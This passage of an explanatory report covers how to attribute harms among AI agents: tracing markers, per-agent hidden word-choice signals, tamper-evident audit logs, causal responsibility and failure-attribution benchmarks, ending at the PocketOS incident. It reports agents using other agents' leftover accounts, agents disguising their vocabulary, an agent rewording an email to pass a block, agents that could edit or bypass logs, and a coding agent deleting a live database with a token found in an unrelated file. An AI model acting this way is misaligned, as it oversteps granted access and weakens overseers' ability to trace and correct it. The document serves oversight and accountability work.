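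A match shows only that an agent read the marker, which doesn't prove that it did the damage. All five instances in the database example might read the same marked file, so a search would return all five sessions. The database could avoid this by including a different code in its replies on each connection. The company might even be able to trace an instance that has already stopped by asking the vendor to search for text the database returned just before the deletion, since any sufficiently long and unique text can serve as an exact marker.

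Marker-based tracing could also be used for surveillance. For example, an authority could plant a marker on a page about a protest and learn whose agents had read it. Chocron and colleagues want vendors to accept only authorised requests with a legitimate basis, keep a record of them, and search without revealing unrelated sessions to the authority. Their scheme also keeps requests secret from the operator so that a culprit isn't warned, but this means a wrongly matched customer can't object at that stage. Protection against surveillance therefore depends on who may authorise a request and who reviews the results.

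The method fails when an operator runs an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) on its own computers, because no vendor then has a log to search. It can still work if the operator rents access to the model from a hosting company.

A successful trace leads to an account, which may not belong to the person responsible. An operator might use a stolen account, and agents can also use accounts that aren't their own. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes agents in the institute's security tests that found and used accounts another agent had left behind.

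### Identity encoded in text

Sometimes an investigator has only a finished document that several agents wrote. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes Implicit Execution Tracing, a method that hides each agent's identity in its choice of words.

Each agent has a secret key. A language model chooses each token (a unit of text) from several candidates with different probabilities. The software uses the key and the preceding few tokens to make some choices slightly more likely. One agent might favour "begin" over "start" after one phrase and the reverse after another. A reader would not notice, but over a long passage the choices fit that agent's key better than any other.

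An auditor with a register of the keys scores short stretches of the document against each key. Where the best-fitting key changes, the auditor places a boundary between two agents' contributions. In tests with four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. Language models guessing from the text alone got 19% to 32% right.

The researchers also tested whether the hidden signal helps identify the agent responsible for a failed task. With intact transcripts, three existing methods named the right agent in 35% to 54% of cases. Without the agents' names, accuracy fell to between 0% and 4%. The hidden signal raised it to between 21% and 25%, a large improvement, but an investigator would still usually blame the wrong agent.

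Chocron and colleagues argue that hidden signals in a model's output can at best identify the model, not the customer's account. That is true if everyone who uses a model shares one key, but Implicit Execution Tracing gives each agent its own key. A vendor could in principle do the same for each account. The vendor would then have to compare a text with perhaps millions of keys, and some would match by chance unless the text was long.

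The software that runs the model has to apply the key as it generates text, so an operator renting a model would probably need the vendor's help. The method also assumes that agents cooperate. Nian and colleagues do not test it against forgery, and anyone who obtained an agent's key could presumably imitate that agent's signal. Heavy rewriting weakens the signal, so if a parent agent rewrites a sub-agent's draft report, the sub-agent's contribution may become impossible to detect.

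The method works better for reports than for database commands. A command to delete a table has only a few tokens and allows almost no choice of wording, which leaves little room for a hidden signal. To trace the loss of the address table to a particular instance, the company would still need a separate credential for each instance.

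## Logs that can serve as evidence

If each instance has its own credential, the company can tell which one deleted the address table. To explain the deletion, an investigator also needs to know what the instance had read, what prompted it to act, and the order of events. The investigator needs good reason to trust the record as well.

### Debugging logs and audit logs

A *debugging log* helps programmers find out why their own software failed. They know the system, have no reason to distrust the log, and can often run the program again if an entry is missing. An *audit log* records actions so that someone who was not present can reconstruct what happened. That person may work for a customer, an insurer or a court, and may suspect whoever kept the log. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) points out that debugging logs do not establish who wrote an entry, the order of the entries, or whether any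 are missing.

Programmers also often save money by keeping only a sample of their debugging records. If they keep records of 10% of agent runs, chosen independently, they have a 1% chance of keeping both runs in a clash between two agents. They can still find common bugs from the sample, but they will rarely be able to use it to explain a particular loss.

To reconstruct a race, an investigator needs eight facts about each action:

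| Field | Ben's write to the to-do list | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Instance | ben-1 | Tells Ben's instances apart |
| Principal | Ben | Identifies whose task it was |
| Action | Replace the whole file | Distinguishes writes from reads |
| Object | The to-do file | Leads to other instances that used the same data |
| Version read | 1 | Reveals a stale read |
| Version written | 3 | Places the write among the others |
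| Result | Saved | Distinguishes a change from a failed attempt |
| Prompt | Ben's request to add "backup" | Connects the action to an instruction or message |

The version read is the easiest to overlook. Here is a log of five writes to the to-do list, in which the descriptions of the changes come from comparing each version with the one before:

| Line | Instance | Change to the list | Version written | Version read |
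|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ana-1 | Adds "login page" and "prices" | 1 | None |
| 2 | ana-2 | Adds "certificate" | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | ben-1 | Adds "backup", removes "certificate" | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | ben-2 | Adds "newsletter", removes "prices" | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | ana-3 | Removes "login page" | 5 | 4 |

Lines 3 and 4 each add one item and remove another, so without the last column a reader would assume that someone had finished both removed tasks. The last column shows that ben-2 had read the version containing "prices" before removing that item. But ben-1 started from version 1 and never saw "certificate", so line 3 is a lost update. In general, a write that replaces a whole file and produces version n should start from version n − 1.

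For other faults, the log needs to record the version of everything the instance relied on, not only the object it changed. In the backup example, that means the list of backups each agent had read. The log also needs to include searches and their results. Without agent A's listing of the deployments and its result, a log of the trial-deployment clash would omit half of the conflict.

An instance's name may also not be enough to connect an action to a task. Suppose Ben asks one instance to remove old addresses and to prepare a mailing, and the log shows that it deleted the address table. Either task could have led to the deletion. Mishra and Sharad (2026) prove more generally in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* that if no field depends on which delegation an action belonged to, the same log fits more than one assignment of actions to delegations.

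The paper's example of this result contains a mistake. It sorts six events once by trace and once by tool, and presents the results as two different assignments. They are identical, because the three events in the first trace are also the only three that use the file-storage tool. The proof does not depend on the example.

A session number is not enough to trace a tool call to the delegation behind it, because retries can spread one delegation over several sessions and sub-agents may have their own. Mishra and Sharad propose a gateway that attaches the delegation's identifier to each tool call as it happens, along with a record of which delegation led to which.

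### Putting events in order

Investigators often sort log entries by time, but clocks on different machines disagree. Suppose instance A mistakenly enters $4 instead of $40 for a lamp in the company's price list, and instance B copies that price to the web shop. The clock on A's machine is three minutes fast.

| Event | Actual time | Recorded time | Logical clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| A writes $4 in the price list | 10:01 | 10:04 | 1 |
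| B reads $4 in the price list | 10:02 | 10:02 | 2 |
| B writes $4 in the web shop | 10:03 | 10:03 | 3 |

When the two writes are sorted by recorded time, the wrong price appears first in the web shop and a minute later in the price list, so B seems to have made the mistake and A to have copied it. A careful investigator can tell from the log that something is wrong with this order only if the log also includes B's read, which took place two minutes before anyone had supposedly entered the $4.

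Lamport's *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, published in 1978, defines an order that does not depend on the time of day. Event a *happened before* event b in any of these cases:

1. Both occurred in the same process, and a came first.
2. a was the sending of a message and b was its receipt.
3. a happened before some third event, which happened before b.

If neither event happened before the other, they are *concurrent*, and neither can have affected the other.

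A *logical clock* gives events numbers that follow this order. Each process keeps a counter, raises it between events and attaches its value to every message. A process that receives a message raises its own counter above the attached number. In the example, the price list stores A's number with the price, so reading the price works like receiving a message. B therefore numbers its read 2 and its write to the web shop 3, regardless of the time on either machine.

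A lower Lamport timestamp does not prove that an event happened first, because concurrent events get numbers too. *Vector clocks*, which keep a separate counter for each process, can show whether one event preceded another or the two were concurrent. Even a proven order shows only that agent A's write could have affected agent B's. To establish that it did, an investigator has to look at what B read and wrote.

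Version numbers already give the order of writes to a single file. Logical clocks are more useful when damage spreads across several files or systems.

Neither kind of logical clock tracks influence that passes outside the system. In Lamport's example, someone makes a request on one computer and then telephones a friend, who makes a request on another. The second request can get the lower number because the computers have no record of the call. The same could happen if Ana read her instance's report and told Ben about it, and he then gave his own instance a new task.

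Lamport suggests that the friend pass on the number of the first request, or that the computers keep their physical clocks closely synchronised. A typical quartz clock gains or loses about one part in a million, which is less than a tenth of a second a day, so an error of several minutes usually means someone set the clock wrongly. An audit log should keep both kinds of time, since the clock time also helps investigators connect entries to phone calls and meetings.

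### Protecting the record

An investigator also has to rule out that somebody changed the log afterwards. *Auditable Agents* (Nian et al., April 2026) ranks protection on four levels. At level 0, someone can alter entries without leaving a trace. At level 1, the log is append-only, so nobody can delete or reorder entries. Level 2 adds a hash chain, and level 3 adds digital signatures.

In a *hash chain*, each entry comes with a hash calculated from its own contents and the previous entry's hash:

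hₖ = H(hₖ₋₁, eₖ)

Here eₖ is the k-th entry, and H is a function for which nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output. If someone edits line 3 of the to-do log, the line no longer matches its hash, and correcting the hash breaks the link to line 4.

However, a person who controls the whole log can change an entry and recalculate every later hash, or cut off the last few entries and leave a shorter but valid chain. Someone else must hold a recent hash to detect this. If the company sends its latest hash to an outside auditor every hour, it cannot change older entries without creating a mismatch. It could still change entries logged since it last sent a hash.

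A signature lets outsiders check who vouched for an entry without relying on the system that stored it, but a signed or hashed entry can still be false.

The agent should have no access to the log. An agent that can run shell commands may be able to edit log files on its own machine or start a program that bypasses the logging code. Operators can prevent this by sending every tool call through a gateway on another machine, as Anthropic did with its 1,000 agents, and having the gateway write the log.

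A second log from the service that receives the requests is also useful. Comparing the two logs would reveal duplicates caused by automatic retries, like those in Li's experiments.

### PeerReview

Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007), in *PeerReview*, combined these techniques into a classic design for accountability among computers whose owners may not trust one another. It works as follows:

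1. Each computer, or *node*, keeps a hash-chained log of every message it sends and receives.
2. The sender of a message attaches a signed hash of its log, and the recipient returns one with its acknowledgement. Each then has proof that the other logged the exchange.
3. Nodes forward these signed hashes to *witnesses*, which are other nodes with the job of checking a particular node. If a node shows different logs to different partners, its signed hashes will not fit on a single chain.
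4. The witnesses feed the inputs from the node's log into a reference copy of its program. If the outputs differ from those in the log, the witnesses have proof of a fault.

PeerReview guarantees that if a node breaks the rules in a way that affects a correct node, all correct nodes eventually expose or permanently suspect either that node or a faulty accomplice. Exposing a node requires proof, whereas suspecting it means only that it has not answered. PeerReview also guarantees that no correct node ever exposes another correct node, and that a suspected node can clear itself by responding.

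These guarantees assume that a correct program is deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same outputs. Language models usually don't meet this assumption because they choose words partly at random. Even without random choice, processing several requests together can change how a computer rounds numbers, which can change the output. So a different answer on replay does not prove that the model misbehaved. According to Du and Chen, replay can be exact for a fixed model under controlled conditions but gives only statistical evidence for a hosted model.

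An instruction such as "tidy up the database" also has no reference program. Haeberlen and colleagues note that their method detects breaches of a protocol but not of the intention behind it.

Operators can still use the design for the ordinary software around a model by treating the model's saved response as an input and replaying everything else. In the to-do example, the replay would show that the editing tool carried out the request correctly and that the file store worked as designed when it accepted a write based on version 1 even though version 2 existed. The replay would not show whether the model's request was sensible, so an auditor would need an explicit rule for judging that.

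Checking every node thoroughly takes a lot of work. If up to 10% of 1,000 nodes may be faulty, the full guarantee requires 100 witnesses for each node. If the operator accepts a 0.1% chance that some node has only faulty witnesses, the formula in *PeerReview* reduces the number per node to six. The formula assumes that faults are independent, so six might be too few if the witnesses were instances of the same model.

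### Five dimensions of auditability

PeerReview checks whether a program ran correctly, but an auditor of agents usually has to decide whether an action broke a policy and who was responsible. Nian and colleagues define five conditions for such a verdict:

| Dimension | Auditor's question | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The log includes a database call but not the query |
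| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | The log omits an earlier attempt that a safeguard blocked |
| Policy checkability | Can the auditor decide whether the action complied? | The log lacks a field that the rule depends on |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The log names a sub-agent but not the agent that gave it the task |
| Evidence integrity | Is the evidence trustworthy? | Someone can change entries without detection |

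Whether an action was acceptable can depend on its context. In one of the paper's examples, an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, and the agent changes the text and gets a person's approval. If the log contains only the email that went out, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent was getting around the policy. When a step is missing from the log, an auditor also cannot tell whether it never happened or nobody recorded it. Explicit entries at the start and end of each phase may resolve this, though Nian and colleagues treat the problem as open.

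The paper divides the available methods into three classes. *Detect* methods inspect code and settings before deployment, and *enforce* methods check actions while an agent is running. *Recover* methods reconstruct events afterwards from the remaining evidence, so they cannot restore a field that nobody recorded. Enforcement matters most for the log because it is the only stage at which software can both observe an action and create a protected record of it.

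Nian and colleagues support each class with separate measurements. For detection, a scan of six open-source agent projects produced 617 security findings, of which 269 were critical. In 64% of the findings, tools accepted unchecked input from the model. Insecure tools make a log less trustworthy, but the scan did not measure what the projects logged.

For enforcement, the paper reports on Aegis, a program that checks each tool call and allows it, blocks it or holds it for human review. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, which is negligible compared with the seconds inference takes. The delay was measured over 1,000 consecutive calls, so it does not show how Aegis would perform with hundreds of agents calling at once.

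Aegis writes a signed, hash-chained log of each call's arguments and output. Because the output of a read includes the text that the instance received, an auditor could match that text to a version of the to-do list and find the lost update. The log does not contain the full chain of delegation, so it might not lead back to Ben.

The evidence for recovery comes from signals hidden in agents' word choices, but investigators using these signals still named the wrong agent most of the time. The researchers made all three sets of measurements with tools they had built themselves. They have not yet fully audited a single system, and they do not say how complete a log must be in practice.

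### What tracing standards record

Many operators already collect data with OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does. Its basic unit is a *span*, which describes one operation, such as a tool call. Linked spans form a *trace*. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines the fields for tool calls, and its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines the fields for the agents that make them.

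| Fact needed to reconstruct a race | What the conventions provide |
|---|---|
| Instance | Agent ID and conversation ID, where available |
| Principal | No field |
| Action | Tool name; arguments are optional |
| Object | A data source ID in some cases; otherwise only in the arguments |
| Version read | No field |
| Version written | No field |
| Result | Type of error, if any; the full result is optional |
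| Prompt | Instructions and messages are optional |

"Optional" here means the software leaves the data out unless someone turns on its collection. OpenTelemetry explains that the data is often large and sensitive, and storing it may be costly or conflict with regulations. With the default settings, the five writes to the to-do list might appear as five successful calls to the same tool.

The agent ID may identify a configured agent rather than one running copy of it, so the conversation ID is often a better way to identify the running copy. Honeycomb, which sells software for analysing traces, advises operators to give each agent its own name, because its display labels an agent's spans "Unknown" if the name is missing.

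TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI Spec Has an Implicit Reader* argues that the conventions suit a developer looking for bugs better than an auditor. It points out that they have no field for recording whether a policy permitted a tool call or a person approved it. Operators can add such fields, but another company's auditor may not know how to interpret them. In November, *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) was still calling for a common format across systems.

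Links between spans follow calls, such as one agent starting another, but two agents that clash over a file may never call each other. Their traces then have no link, so an investigator has to connect them through the file and its versions. The conventions have no dedicated fields for these.

The conventions may improve, since they are still in development. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the project moved them to a separate repository in June to develop them independently, but had not made an official release there by 21 August.

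### Reasons, secrets and volume

A log can include an agent's explanation of its action. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues that software should record reasoning as it happens, because nobody can in general reconstruct it faithfully from an agent's saved state. But the explanation is text the model produced, and it may omit or misstate what influenced the action. In Anthropic's June incident, some agents decided to disguise their vocabulary.

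Investigators can check part of an explanation against the rest of the log. If an instance writes that it deleted the address table because a note described the table as obsolete, they can check whether it had read such a note, but they cannot determine from the log whether it would have kept the table without the note.

Full logs also create risks. Prompts and tool results can contain customers' addresses, passwords and access tokens, so a thief who copies the log may gain more than from any single system it covers. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that detailed audit records can conflict with privacy rules that require organisations to keep as little personal data as possible, but do not resolve the conflict.

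One partial solution is to store the sensitive text separately and put only its hash in the chain. The company can then delete a customer's data without breaking the chain, and an auditor can confirm before the deletion that nobody has altered the text. But a plain hash does not hide short or predictable data. Someone could find a phone number by hashing every possible number until one matched.

Large groups of agents produce more log entries than people can read. If each agent in Anthropic's Fermat project had made two tool calls a minute, the 28.7-hour run would have generated about 3.4 million entries. A person reading one per second would need 40 days without a break. This volume hinders spotting trouble early more than it hinders investigating a known loss, because an investigator can start from the damaged file and trace its versions backwards.

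A log does not stop an action. Haeberlen and colleagues warn that accountability alone is not enough where faults have serious and irreversible effects, such as the deletion of every copy of a file. A gateway that can block calls offers some protection. It can also be required to save an entry describing each action before carrying it out, then add the result afterwards. If the system crashes in between, investigators can see from the unfinished entry that the outcome is uncertain. However, this requirement means that agents cannot work while the log is unavailable.

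### How much to record

Recording everything gives investigators the best chance of explaining an unexpected fault, but it costs the most and carries the greatest privacy risk. An operator could instead record only consequential actions, such as writes, payments, emails and changes to permissions. The log would be smaller and would still include most of the actions someone might have to answer for.

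A selective log, which records only consequential actions, omits the reads that races depend on because they seem harmless when they happen. These would include the reads behind the lost to-do item, the trial deployment and the two deleted backups. An operator cannot solve this by choosing the important reads in advance, because a read often becomes important only when another agent changes the data.

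A better compromise is to log every tool call, including reads, but vary the detail. Each call would get a short entry with the eight fields, using references or hashes for long texts. Entries for consequential actions would also include the full arguments and results. The operator could keep complete contexts in separate storage with restricted access and delete them sooner than the log entries.

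How long to keep logs depends on how long damage can stay hidden. Haeberlen and colleagues recommend keeping entries for at least several months. The missing certificate took three weeks to cause trouble, so a company that deleted its logs after seven days would have had no relevant records left to investigate.

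## Finding the cause when every agent did its task

In the trial-deployment example, Agent B took the last harmful action when it copied geo's bad image, but that does not explain the harm, because B was doing its task and Agent A was about to repair geo.

### The but-for test

Lawyers and philosophers often begin with the *but-for test*, under which an event is a cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. Several features of the trial-deployment example pass this test:

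| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| B reads geo's image after A has repaired it | B copies the good image |
| A lists the deployments after B has created the trial | A finds four faulty deployments and repairs them all |
| The operator makes one agent wait for the other | One of the two results above |
| Nobody releases the faulty update | There is no bad image to copy |

The timing of both agents, the missing coordination and the original faulty update therefore all qualify as causes. The test identifies conditions that were necessary for the harm but gives no way to choose between them.

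The answer also depends on which alternative the investigator compares with the real event. If B had done nothing, there would have been no trial deployment and no harm. If A had done nothing, the trial would still have run on the bad image, because B copied that image before A repaired anything. An investigator who deletes actions from the log one at a time will therefore blame B alone. The investigator can see A's part only by asking what would have happened if A had acted earlier or later.

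### When two agents delete the same table

The but-for test gives wrong answers when one action would have made up for the absence of another. Suppose the instances cleanup-4 and cleanup-5 each mark the address table for deletion, and a nightly program deletes every table that has at least one mark. If either instance had not marked the table, the program would still have deleted it because of the other's mark, so under the test neither mark caused the loss. This is *overdetermination*, in which several events each suffice for the same harm.

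Now suppose the instances delete the table directly. The command from cleanup-4 succeeds at 14:32:05, and the one from cleanup-5 arrives two seconds later and fails because the table no longer exists. This is *pre-emption*, in which one event causes a harm before another can. Although cleanup-4 deleted the table, it does not count as a cause under the but-for test, because cleanup-5 would otherwise have deleted the table.

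Defining the harm as the loss of the table at exactly 14:32:05 could fix the test, but a two-second difference doesn't matter to a company that has lost its customers' addresses. Under this definition, anything that slightly delayed the deletion would also count as a cause of it.

These cases may be more common among agents than among employees, since instances of one model often make the same choice. An investigator needs both each command and its result to tell pre-emption from overdetermination. If nobody can establish which deletion came first, the law's rules for uncertain causes apply.

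### Actual causes and degrees of responsibility

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition of *actual cause* in 2005 that handles such cases, and Halpern revised it in 2015. Under the revised version, an event is a cause of a harm if both happened and if changing the event, while holding some other facts fixed as they were, would have prevented the harm. A cause can consist of several events together, but it can't include unnecessary ones.

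In the pre-emption case, cleanup-5's command deleted nothing. If we hold that fact fixed and remove cleanup-4's command, the table survives, so cleanup-4's command is a cause. We can't show the same for cleanup-5's command, whichever facts we hold fixed. In the case of the two marks, only removing both would have saved the table, so the pair is the cause and each mark is part of it.

Hana Chockler and Halpern added a *degree of responsibility* in 2004:

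1 / (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the event decisive. Each of the two marks becomes decisive only if the other is removed, so k is 1 and each mark has a degree of 1/2.

Suppose five instances review a change that turns out to be harmful, and the software accepts it if at least three approve:

| Approvals | Other votes that must change (k) | Degree for each approving instance |
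|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 2 | 1/3 |

An instance's degree of responsibility falls as more of the other instances approve, but an operator can't reduce its own responsibility by adding reviewers. If one operator runs all five instances and could have withheld the change, its decision to go ahead has a degree of 1.

These degrees are not shares of the blame, because they can add up to more than 1. With three approvals, each approving instance has a degree of 1, so the total is 3. A company that wants to divide the cost of the damage needs another rule.

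The degrees also do little to distinguish between the conditions in most races. In the trial-deployment example, each change in the first table would have prevented the harm by itself, so k is 0 and every condition has a degree of 1. The same is true of the two deleted backups, because keeping either one would have been enough. Choosing between such conditions requires a judgement about what each party should have done.

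### Who let the agents share state?

One such judgement is that responsibility for a race lies with whoever let the agents share state without coordination. The argument runs as follows:

1. Each agent acted correctly on what it could know.
2. The harm came from the way their actions interleaved.
3. Someone could have controlled the interleaving.
4. That party is therefore responsible for the harm.

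Whether an agent acted correctly "on what it could know" depends on how much it should have tried to find out. One could argue that a competent agent checks again just before it does something irreversible, since this takes little effort and is effective. If one other writer changes an object every ten minutes on average, a reading has a 26% chance of being stale after three minutes but only a 0.8% chance after five seconds. An agent that deletes a backup without checking again that another exists has arguably not acted correctly, and some of the responsibility then moves to whoever designed or instructed it.

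Checking again would not have helped agent B, however. Agent A repaired geo only after B had created the trial, so B would have read the same bad image. Creating a trial with no running copies was also easy to reverse. The later release was the step that would harm customers, so whoever carries it out has the strongest reason to check again.

A had a better opportunity because it saw the trial in its final listing, but it left the trial alone. Whether this was a mistake depends on whether A's task covered deployments created after the faulty update, which the person who wrote the task could have specified in one sentence.

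The interleaving caused the harm in the trial deployment, in the sense that the harm would not have occurred if the agents had run one after the other, in either order. But the harm also required the faulty update, so whoever released it contributed too. The interleaving did not cause the clash over the build folder, because one of those orders fails as well. The fault there lies in the instructions.

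Control is easiest to establish when one operator runs both agents. In the trial-deployment example, the operator could have run them in turn, which would have taken about 18 seconds longer. Control is harder to establish when the agents belong to different companies and share only a repository. Each company controls its own agent, and the platform's owner may be able to reject outdated writes but usually does not know what each agent has read.

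The conclusion does not yet follow, because a party can be able to prevent a harm without having a duty to do so. The makers of Kubernetes could perhaps have prevented this harm too. The argument needs a further premise, that the party should have controlled the interleaving because it could foresee the danger and had a reasonable way to avoid it.

The danger is sometimes hard to foresee. Lyu and colleagues point out that systems such as Claude Code's agent teams tell agents to work on separate sets of files. A and B never changed the same object, so the loss could have happened even if the operator had taken this common precaution. An operator who took it has a better defence than one who took no precautions, but that defence weakens as such cases become widely known.

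With the added premise, the argument shows that an operator is responsible if it starts several agents on one live system, has reason to expect their tasks to overlap, and does nothing to coordinate them. It does not show that the operator alone is responsible.

### How well software finds the responsible agent

Reading long logs is slow, so researchers have tried to automate the search for the agent and step responsible for a failure. The benchmark Who&When, published in 2025, contains 184 logs of failed tasks. In each log, experts labelled the agent responsible and its *decisive error*, the earliest step whose correction would have made the task succeed. The best methods at the time identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%.

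Results had improved by late 2026. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) traces how an error spreads from step to step and picks out at most four suspects. A language model then judges whether correcting each suspect would have saved the task. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) works backwards from the final result through handovers and repeated details, so that the model examines only related steps closely. Luo, Ling and Fang also tested CoLFA on LongRCA, a benchmark whose logs average 156 steps.

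| Method | Logs | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best methods of 2025 | Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Liao and colleagues | Who&When, 58 mostly long logs | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Liao and colleagues | Who&When, 126 mostly short logs | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Luo and colleagues, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Who&When, all logs | 69.6% | 46.2% |
| Luo and colleagues, with GLM-5.3-Flash | LongRCA | 52.3% | 23.6% |

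The rows are not fully comparable because Luo and colleagues gave the model the correct answer to each Who&When task, which an investigator often lacks, while Liao and colleagues did not. Still, on Who&When, both methods identified the right agent in about two-thirds of cases or more and the right step in at most half.

Scores are higher on other data sets. *BLADE* (2026) averaged 57.6% for the step across five sets of logs, but a model that was simply shown the whole log scored 52.0% on the same sets. Much of the gap between BLADE's score and those in the table may therefore come from differences in the logs.

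The highest scores come from artificial failures. *Who&When Pro* provides 12,326 failed runs, each made by replaying a successful run up to some point and then inserting an error. On its text logs, *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the step that caused the failure 90.9% of the time, using a simple program that compares words and fragments of words. On 218 natural failures, the same approach found the step only 27.1% of the time, even after being retrained on such failures.

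The program may partly be recognising signs of the insertion. It still found 86.8% of the inserted errors after Duan and colleagues hid the task descriptions and masked the content words. When they tested it on kinds of agent system absent from its training data, it scored 49.0%, slightly below the 49.4% from always choosing the last step. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) also found cues in Who&When Pro that give away the error's location. In one group of runs, choosing the last step that contained any written reasoning located the error 99.7% of the time.

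An investigator can use these methods to decide which part of a log to read first. They are too unreliable to justify blaming anyone, particularly when the failure is natural and the log is long.

### Can one label describe a race?

Who&When and most of its successors look for one faulty step, but experts often disagree about which step that is. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three specialists independently annotated 289 logs. They differed on the failing step in up to about 60% of cases, often because they had different ideas of how the agents should have approached the task. The paper argues that models look worse than they are when a benchmark accepts only one answer.

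Allowing several answers would help with races, but three problems would remain. One is that these benchmarks start from a failed task, and in the trial deployment A and B both completed theirs. The harm is visible only if someone compares the state of the cluster with what it would have been had A and B run one after the other, in either order.

The definition of a decisive error also requires a step to correct, but A's listing and B's reading were both accurate. If "correcting" a step can mean moving it to another time, the earliest decisive step is A's listing. If it means replacing a wrong action with a right one, an annotator might choose B's creation of the trial, or find no error at all. The label would then depend more on the annotator's convention than on what the agents did.

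Finally, the benchmarks assume that exactly one agent acts at each step. The actions of A and B can be listed in order this way, but a label on a single step cannot show that the fault lies in the order of several. High scores on existing benchmarks are therefore not evidence that a method can explain a race. A benchmark for races would need to label a set of reads and writes, the dependencies between them, and at least one order that would have avoided the harm.

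### Audita

Audita, which Du and Chen presented in August 2026, was designed for harms with several causes or none. It computes causes only from records whose origin it can verify. Every message between agents carries its author's signature, a list of the earlier messages it acts on, and a statement of the effect it is meant to have. After an incident, the analysis works as follows:

1. The operator defines the harm as a condition that the record shows to be true, such as a robot coming too close to a worker.
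2. Audita collects the verified messages that led to the harm and sets aside any whose intended effect never happened. This removes pre-empted actions.
3. It grades the remaining candidates using Halpern's definition and the degree of responsibility. A required message that nobody sent, such as an order to halt, can also be a cause.
4. It reruns the incident without each supposed cause and reports only those whose removal prevents the harm or makes it sufficiently less likely.
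5. It checks whether each party broke a duty that someone had registered in advance.

Audita's verdict separates causing a harm from being at fault for it. This matters because a malicious agent can turn an innocent one into a cause. Suppose the malicious agent sends a harmful command only if a particular innocent agent has sent a message. Removing that message would then have prevented the harm, which makes the innocent agent a cause. In 600 simulated attacks of this and a related kind, Audita always found the innocent agent to be a cause but never at fault, because it had broken no duty.

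Du and Chen tested Audita on groups of agents solving school mathematics problems. They scored each method by the total difference between the degrees of responsibility it reported and the correct ones, so lower is better. A language model asked to name the culprit scored 0.589. Audita scored 0.159 without seeing the correct answers to the problems, and 0.408 when they removed its check of duties.

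They also built a benchmark of simulated robot accidents, with patterns drawn from 42 real accident reports. Audita made no errors on the benchmark's five main patterns, which included overdetermination and pre-emption. In 300 accidents for which nobody was responsible, Audita identified nobody as responsible, while the language models always named someone, even though the prompt offered "none" as an answer.

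These scores partly reflect how the correct answers were defined, because they come from the same theory of responsibility that Audita applies. Audita also needs to rerun incidents, which the logs in Who&When do not allow. On those logs, a reduced version found the right agent in 40.8% of cases and the right step in 32.1%, about the same as language models reading the same logs.

Computation time also limits the exact method, doubling with each additional candidate. Eight candidates take about a second, so twenty would take over an hour and thirty about seven weeks.

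For races, the greater difficulty is that agents affect one another through shared state without exchanging messages. Du and Chen acknowledge that Audita cannot detect influence outside the recorded channel. When they moved 31% of the coordination outside it, Audita missed some of the responsibility but assigned none wrongly. An operator could narrow this gap by sending every read and write through the recorded channel.

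Even then, Audita's model considers only whether each message was present, not when it came. In the trial-deployment example, this would single out B, for the reason given earlier. The missing coordination could count as a cause only if, before the incident, someone had registered a duty to coordinate, such as a duty on the operator to warn B that a repair was under way. When Du and Chen changed only the registered duties, not the facts, the finding of fault changed in 69.8% of incidents.

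### Tracing an action to its basis

An investigator may also have a narrower question, such as where an agent got a particular value. *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, September 2026) presents a method for answering such questions. The method takes an agent's history, one of its actions and a question in ordinary language, and returns the step where the answer originated and the later steps that carried it forward.

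One action can have several bases, and which one you find depends on what you ask. Suppose an airline's agent cancels a reservation. If you ask why it was allowed to cancel, the answer is in the airline's policy, but if you ask where it got the reservation number, you have to look at the customer's message.

The method works without access to the model that took the action. Three small models each compare the real action with an alternative that lacks the detail in question. The software measures how strongly each part of the history influences that comparison and gives extra weight to parts that resemble the question. If all three models rank the same step first, the software returns it. Otherwise, another language model chooses from their top-ranked steps.

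Liu and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,396 questions about simulated agents, covering the policy behind an action, the origin of a value, the spread of a failure, and the source of unsafe behaviour. On the 1,041 questions in the main test, the method found the right source 64.5% of the time, compared with 60.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best general model they tried. It was slightly worse than Claude at recovering the intermediate steps. On Who&When, it found the decisive step in 23.8% of the shorter logs and 15.5% of the longer ones, well below the specialised methods of late 2026.

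Liu and colleagues say that these traces do not establish what happened inside the model or assign responsibility to individuals. The traces could still help explain a race. An investigator who asks where B got the trial's image should find B's read of geo. B's history alone would not show that A then replaced that image, so the investigator would also have to look up geo's later versions and find out who wrote them.

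## Who answers in law and in practice

Who must repair a loss or pay for it depends on contracts, laws and company rules, so an investigator cannot tell from the causes alone. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of the company PocketOS. There was only one agent, so there was no race and no doubt about which instance acted, but the people and companies involved still disagreed about who was to blame.

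### The PocketOS incident

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use to manage bookings, payments and customer records. Its founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that an AI agent was working on a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a problem with a credential. The agent tried to fix this by deleting a *volume*, a unit of storage at the hosting company Railway. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send Railway a single command. The volume held PocketOS's live data, and the deletion took nine seconds.

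| Party | Role | What it controlled |
|---|---|---|
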